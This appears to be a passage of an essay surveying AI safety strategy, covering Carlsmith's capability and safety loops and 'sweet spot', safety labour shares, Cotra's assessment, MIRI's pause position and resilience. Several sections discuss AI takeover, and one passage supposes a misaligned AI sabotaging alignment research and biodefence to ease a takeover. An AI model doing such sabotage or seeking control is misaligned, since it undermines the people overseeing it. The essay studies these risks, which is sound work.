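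People alive today don't all have the same interests either. An 85-year-old with cancer has much less to lose from an early launch than a healthy child does, and nobody has consulted either of them about when to launch.

### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

Bostrom's models take the speed of safety progress as given, whereas Carlsmith looks at how AI could increase it. He describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build better AI systems, which are better at building the next ones. In the safety loop, people use AI they can already control to make more capable AI safe, and then use that AI to do the same for its successors.

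Besides alignment research, the safety loop includes using AI to help people estimate how dangerous a new system is, protect computers and hospitals from attack, and agree to slow down AI development. The aim is for the safety loop to either outpace the capability loop or restrain it. But if companies stop building more capable AI, safety researchers don't get more capable assistants either.

Carlsmith calls the best time for this work the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but has no realistic way to disempower humanity. When the sweet spot ends depends partly on people's defences, so better computer security could make it last longer without any change to the AI. Different jobs may have different sweet spots. For example, AI might be able to help with negotiations before it can do original alignment research.

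There may be no sweet spot if the abilities that make AI useful for safety also make it dangerous. Even if there is one, companies could pass through it too quickly to benefit, or fail to get good safety work out of models that are able to do it. Carlsmith calls the stage beyond it the "spicy zone", where AI systems could take control and people rely on them not to want to. AI could still do safety work there, but only if people had already made enough progress on shaping its motives.

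If there is a sweet spot, a pause within it could be far more useful than an earlier one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's total research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year once it matches human effort. If growth held steady at that rate, about 80% of all AI research done up to any date would have come from the previous six months. If companies then stopped improving their models and kept the existing ones working on safety for just under four months, they would get as much AI labour as had gone into all previous AI research. A pause of the same length a year earlier would yield a twenty-fifth as much.

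This doesn't mean that companies should race until the last moment. Carlsmith says that a plan to race to the brink and then brake gives reason to doubt that anyone will brake in time. Earlier restraint may also make later restraint easier, by giving companies and governments practice in working together. A reader of his essay raised another problem, which is that developers differ in capability and safety, so a careful company could still be in the sweet spot when a careless one had already left it.

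Current models are probably in the lower part of the sweet spot. They can already find fixes for alignment failures that people know how to measure, and nothing suggests they could overpower humanity. But they are much less useful for deciding whether a new system is safe, which is a less clearly defined task.

### How much labour does safety need?

Suppose that every unit of work on capability requires r units of work on safety. A company that does C units of capability work then needs r × C units of safety work. The share of its labour that has to go to safety is:

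rC / (C + rC) = r / (1 + r)

This assumes that an hour of labour achieves as much in either kind of research. AI may be better at capability work, which more often has a clear test of success. The last column of the table shows the share if AI labour is four times as productive in capability work.

| r | Share needed for safety | Share if AI is four times better at capability work |
|---|---|---|
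| 0.25 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 94% |

Nobody knows the value of r. It could be low, because a single good training method might make many later models safer. It could also rise as models grow, as Canale's experiments found for a few individual risks. A company that devotes 5% of its labour to safety is in effect assuming that r is no higher than about 0.05.

It is hard to find out how much AI companies devote to safety now. Epoch AI has broken down their spending into computing for research, computing for running models, and staff, but not safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by their titles. The resulting safety shares are not directly comparable, because it used a list of papers for Google DeepMind and posts on company websites for the other two. Publications are also a poor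 guide to spending. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities research secret and to publicise their safety research, so safety's share of publications is probably higher than its share of spending.

OpenAI made the clearest public promise when it pledged its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. That would have matched r = 0.25 if the company had used no other computing power, but it was buying much more. People familiar with the team also told *Fortune* in 2024 that it never received anything close to the promised amount.

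This record supports the objection that companies will continue to assign most of their AI labour to capability. They already employ thousands of people who could do safety research, and most of them work on making AI more capable or selling it. Companies say they must keep up with competitors, and they will probably still have competitors a few months behind them when AI can do the research. The best reply is that the balance should change as the danger grows, and that it may be reasonable to spend less on safety while models can do only limited harm. Anthropic's recent transfer of engineers to safety work is some evidence that a company can change its priorities. The reply would be more convincing if companies said in advance how much of their labour they would move to safety.

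### Ajeya Cotra's assessment

Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety funding at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), told 80,000 Hours that the idea of using AI to make AI safe is basically sound. She compared it to cars, which helped criminals but also helped the police. She is fairly optimistic about using each generation of AI to manage the risks of the next, but she worries that there may be only a year or so to get it right.

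The companies' plans depend on a period when AI can transform safety research but is not yet uncontrollable. People have to notice this period approaching, and Cotra thinks it has to last at least six months to a year even if nobody slows down. If a system went from useful to vastly superhuman in a few weeks, companies would have no time to use it. The plans could also fail if AI became brilliant at improving AI while remaining poor at everything else. Companies would then see progress speeding up but have no AI able to help with safety, until one of these narrow systems discovered how to build a much more general one.

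Cotra thinks the most likely cause of failure is simply that the companies don't redirect enough labour to safety. They have not committed to putting any particular fraction of their AI labour into safety at the critical time, when they will be under enormous pressure to stay ahead. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety. That could be more safety labour than it had before, but only 0.1% of the total, which is enough only if r is about 0.001.

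Cotra considers it less likely that the AI will be misaligned and deliberately do bad safety work, though she takes the possibility seriously. A misaligned system would have a reason to sabotage both alignment research and defences against biological weapons, since they would make it harder for the system to take over. She thinks that methods for controlling untrusted AI could still get useful work out of early systems.

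A law could require companies to use half of their computing power for safety, but inspectors would have to decide which work counted as safety. For instance, a project that makes a model follow instructions better might improve both its safety and its sales. Cotra thinks regulators don't currently have the technical knowledge to make these decisions. Companies could instead agree on a share among themselves, but that might break competition law.

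Several of her proposals are meant to make a sudden change of direction less necessary:

- Companies should publish their best internal test scores at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months, because a model can speed up research before its public release.
- They should report how much of their code AI both writes and reviews, since this shows how far people have handed over decisions.
- They should increase the share of AI labour that goes to safety gradually, because large organisations are bad at abrupt changes.
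- Governments and charities should start early on projects that take a long time to carry out, such as stockpiling masks and vaccines.

Charities may also have to change what they pay for. More than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on people's salaries, and Cotra expects buying AI labour may eventually be better. But that labour could become very expensive just when it was most useful, so a foundation might invest in chip companies whose shares would rise at the same time. The foundation still might not get the best models if the leading company kept them for itself.

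Cotra would also like a much slower transition. If AI were about to go from automating AI research to vastly superhuman ability in one year, she would want that to take 10 or 20 years instead. She prefers small, steady steps to a long pause followed by a sudden jump. Companies could slow down without stopping by moving part of their AI labour from capability to safety, and the more they moved, the more they would slow down.

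### Problems that cannot wait for superintelligence

If people manage to build an aligned superintelligence, they could ask it to solve everything else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. There is little point in searching by hand for a drug that AI will soon find in a day. They also think that most preparation for advanced nanotechnology can wait, because the technology will probably arrive late.

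Other problems will arrive before the help does. A politician or company leader could use fairly capable AI to seize control of a country, and anyone who succeeded would probably also control the superintelligence that came later. Asking that superintelligence to restore democracy would then be no use. This danger may come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because an AI that helps powerful people has an easier task than one that starts with nothing.

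Some opportunities to act also disappear with time. Governments are now setting precedents for autonomous weapons and the use of outer space, and these precedents can last for decades. The last major agreement on space has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Rivals can agree to share power only before one of them has won, while each would still prefer a guaranteed 20% of it to a 20% chance of all of it.

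AI also cannot speed up some human processes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, but elections and professional training would still take months or years.

They recommend work that would make AI's help available sooner. A government could let officials use advanced models for sensitive work, train those officials to judge the models' advice, and collect the data that a specialised model would need. It could also decide in advance what will count as the start of the rapid period, such as the point when AI does half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Without such a marker, each advance might seem too small to justify an emergency response.

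### Putting protective technology first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed a general principle for this kind of planning, which he called differential technological development. As Betz summarises it, people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up those that reduce such threats. For example, a government could pay for better vaccines and restrict research that makes viruses more contagious, without being for or against technology as a whole.

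Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version of this in 2023 called "d/acc". The name is short for defensive accelerationism, though the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "democratic". According to Carlsmith, Buterin applies the idea to many kinds of technology and to problems as different as Covid and authoritarian government, whereas Carlsmith focuses mainly on using AI labour to keep AI under control.

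Buterin's approach differs from Goertzel's AI Nanny in its emphasis on decentralisation. A household can install an air filter, and a small company can run secure software, without giving anyone power over the world. Such protections are also useful before rivals reach an agreement, and they don't become dangerous if the agreement fails.

The main difficulty is that many technologies are both protective and dangerous, such as models that find software flaws. Safety research can also increase the danger. Researchers who wanted to align AI helped develop training on human feedback, which taught models to follow instructions. It also made ChatGPT much more useful, and ChatGPT's success intensified the race to build AI. Carlsmith lists such side effects among the risks of using AI for safety. He also warns that this plan could give companies an excuse to build dangerous systems, or make people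 complacent about the work they still have to do themselves.

### Does alignment have to come first?

Some critics argue that people must make radical progress on alignment before AI labour can be both safe and helpful. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 work in which Connor Leahy and colleagues say that people who propose aligning AI gradually never explain who will solve the main problem, beyond saying that the unaligned AIs will help.

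As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, thought that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first, for example by copying human minds into computers, and then leave alignment to the more intelligent people who resulted. This could take a very long time, so it would require a long halt to AI development. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since called for a global ban on advanced AI and on the computing infrastructure that supports it.

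In the experiments with automated researchers, current models helped with some alignment problems, which counts against the broadest form of this view. But those problems had clear scores, the agents were not trying to take over, and people could check the results. MIRI is concerned about systems much more capable than people, and all three conditions might be absent with such systems, so success with today's models is weak evidence about whether AI could help align them.

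Carlsmith replies that it would be foolish to give up on what may be the most powerful tool available before making a serious effort to use it. He also doubts that a long worldwide pause is achievable. If it isn't, waiting for enhanced humans would leave safety research at human speed while AI accelerated capability research. AI might also help develop the technology for enhancing human intelligence, although researchers would have to trust it with that work.

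The disagreement is partly about which plan is more likely to fail. MIRI's plan requires countries to keep an agreement for decades, while Carlsmith's requires companies to get reliable help from systems they don't fully understand. A pause would make both plans easier, and Carlsmith thinks restraint would remain extremely important even if AI proved good at alignment research.

### Institutions and resilience

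Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question whether rapid progress in AI will bring equally rapid change to the world. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They criticise AI companies for ignoring these limits, and say many of the industry's harshest critics make the same mistake by concentrating on slowing AI down.

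They also doubt that AI is close to taking over AI research. In their tests, frontier agents attempted open-ended research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on crisp tasks and on fuzzy ones. If they are right, the capability loop may be slower than Cotra fears, but the parts of the safety loop that require judgement may be slower too.

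Cotra has noticed that people expect AI to change the world at very different speeds. Estimates of its peak effect on economic growth range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to total growth of more than 1,000% a year. People who want opposite policies could therefore be hoping for fairly similar speeds. Many who want faster AI expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like to shorten that to 35, while many who want slower AI expect society to be overturned within a few years or less and would like the change to take ten.

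Kapoor and colleagues have good historical reasons to expect delays in medicine, education and government, but those delays could hold back the help from AI more than the danger. A hospital needs approval, training and money before it can adopt an AI security system, while a criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out. AI companies can also use their own models for research without waiting for anyone else.

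This strengthens the case for resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital has it if it keeps tested backups and its staff know how to work without computers. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to depend entirely on developers aligning those models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be more ordinary.

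Resilience also has an advantage while timing is disputed, because backups, spare equipment and trained staff are useful whether AI transforms the world in two years or fifty, and even if the next emergency has nothing to do with AI. They would do much less against a misaligned system that could overpower the people who rely on them. Kapoor and colleagues still include alignment among the defences they favour, and the share of effort alignment should get depends largely on how likely such a system is.
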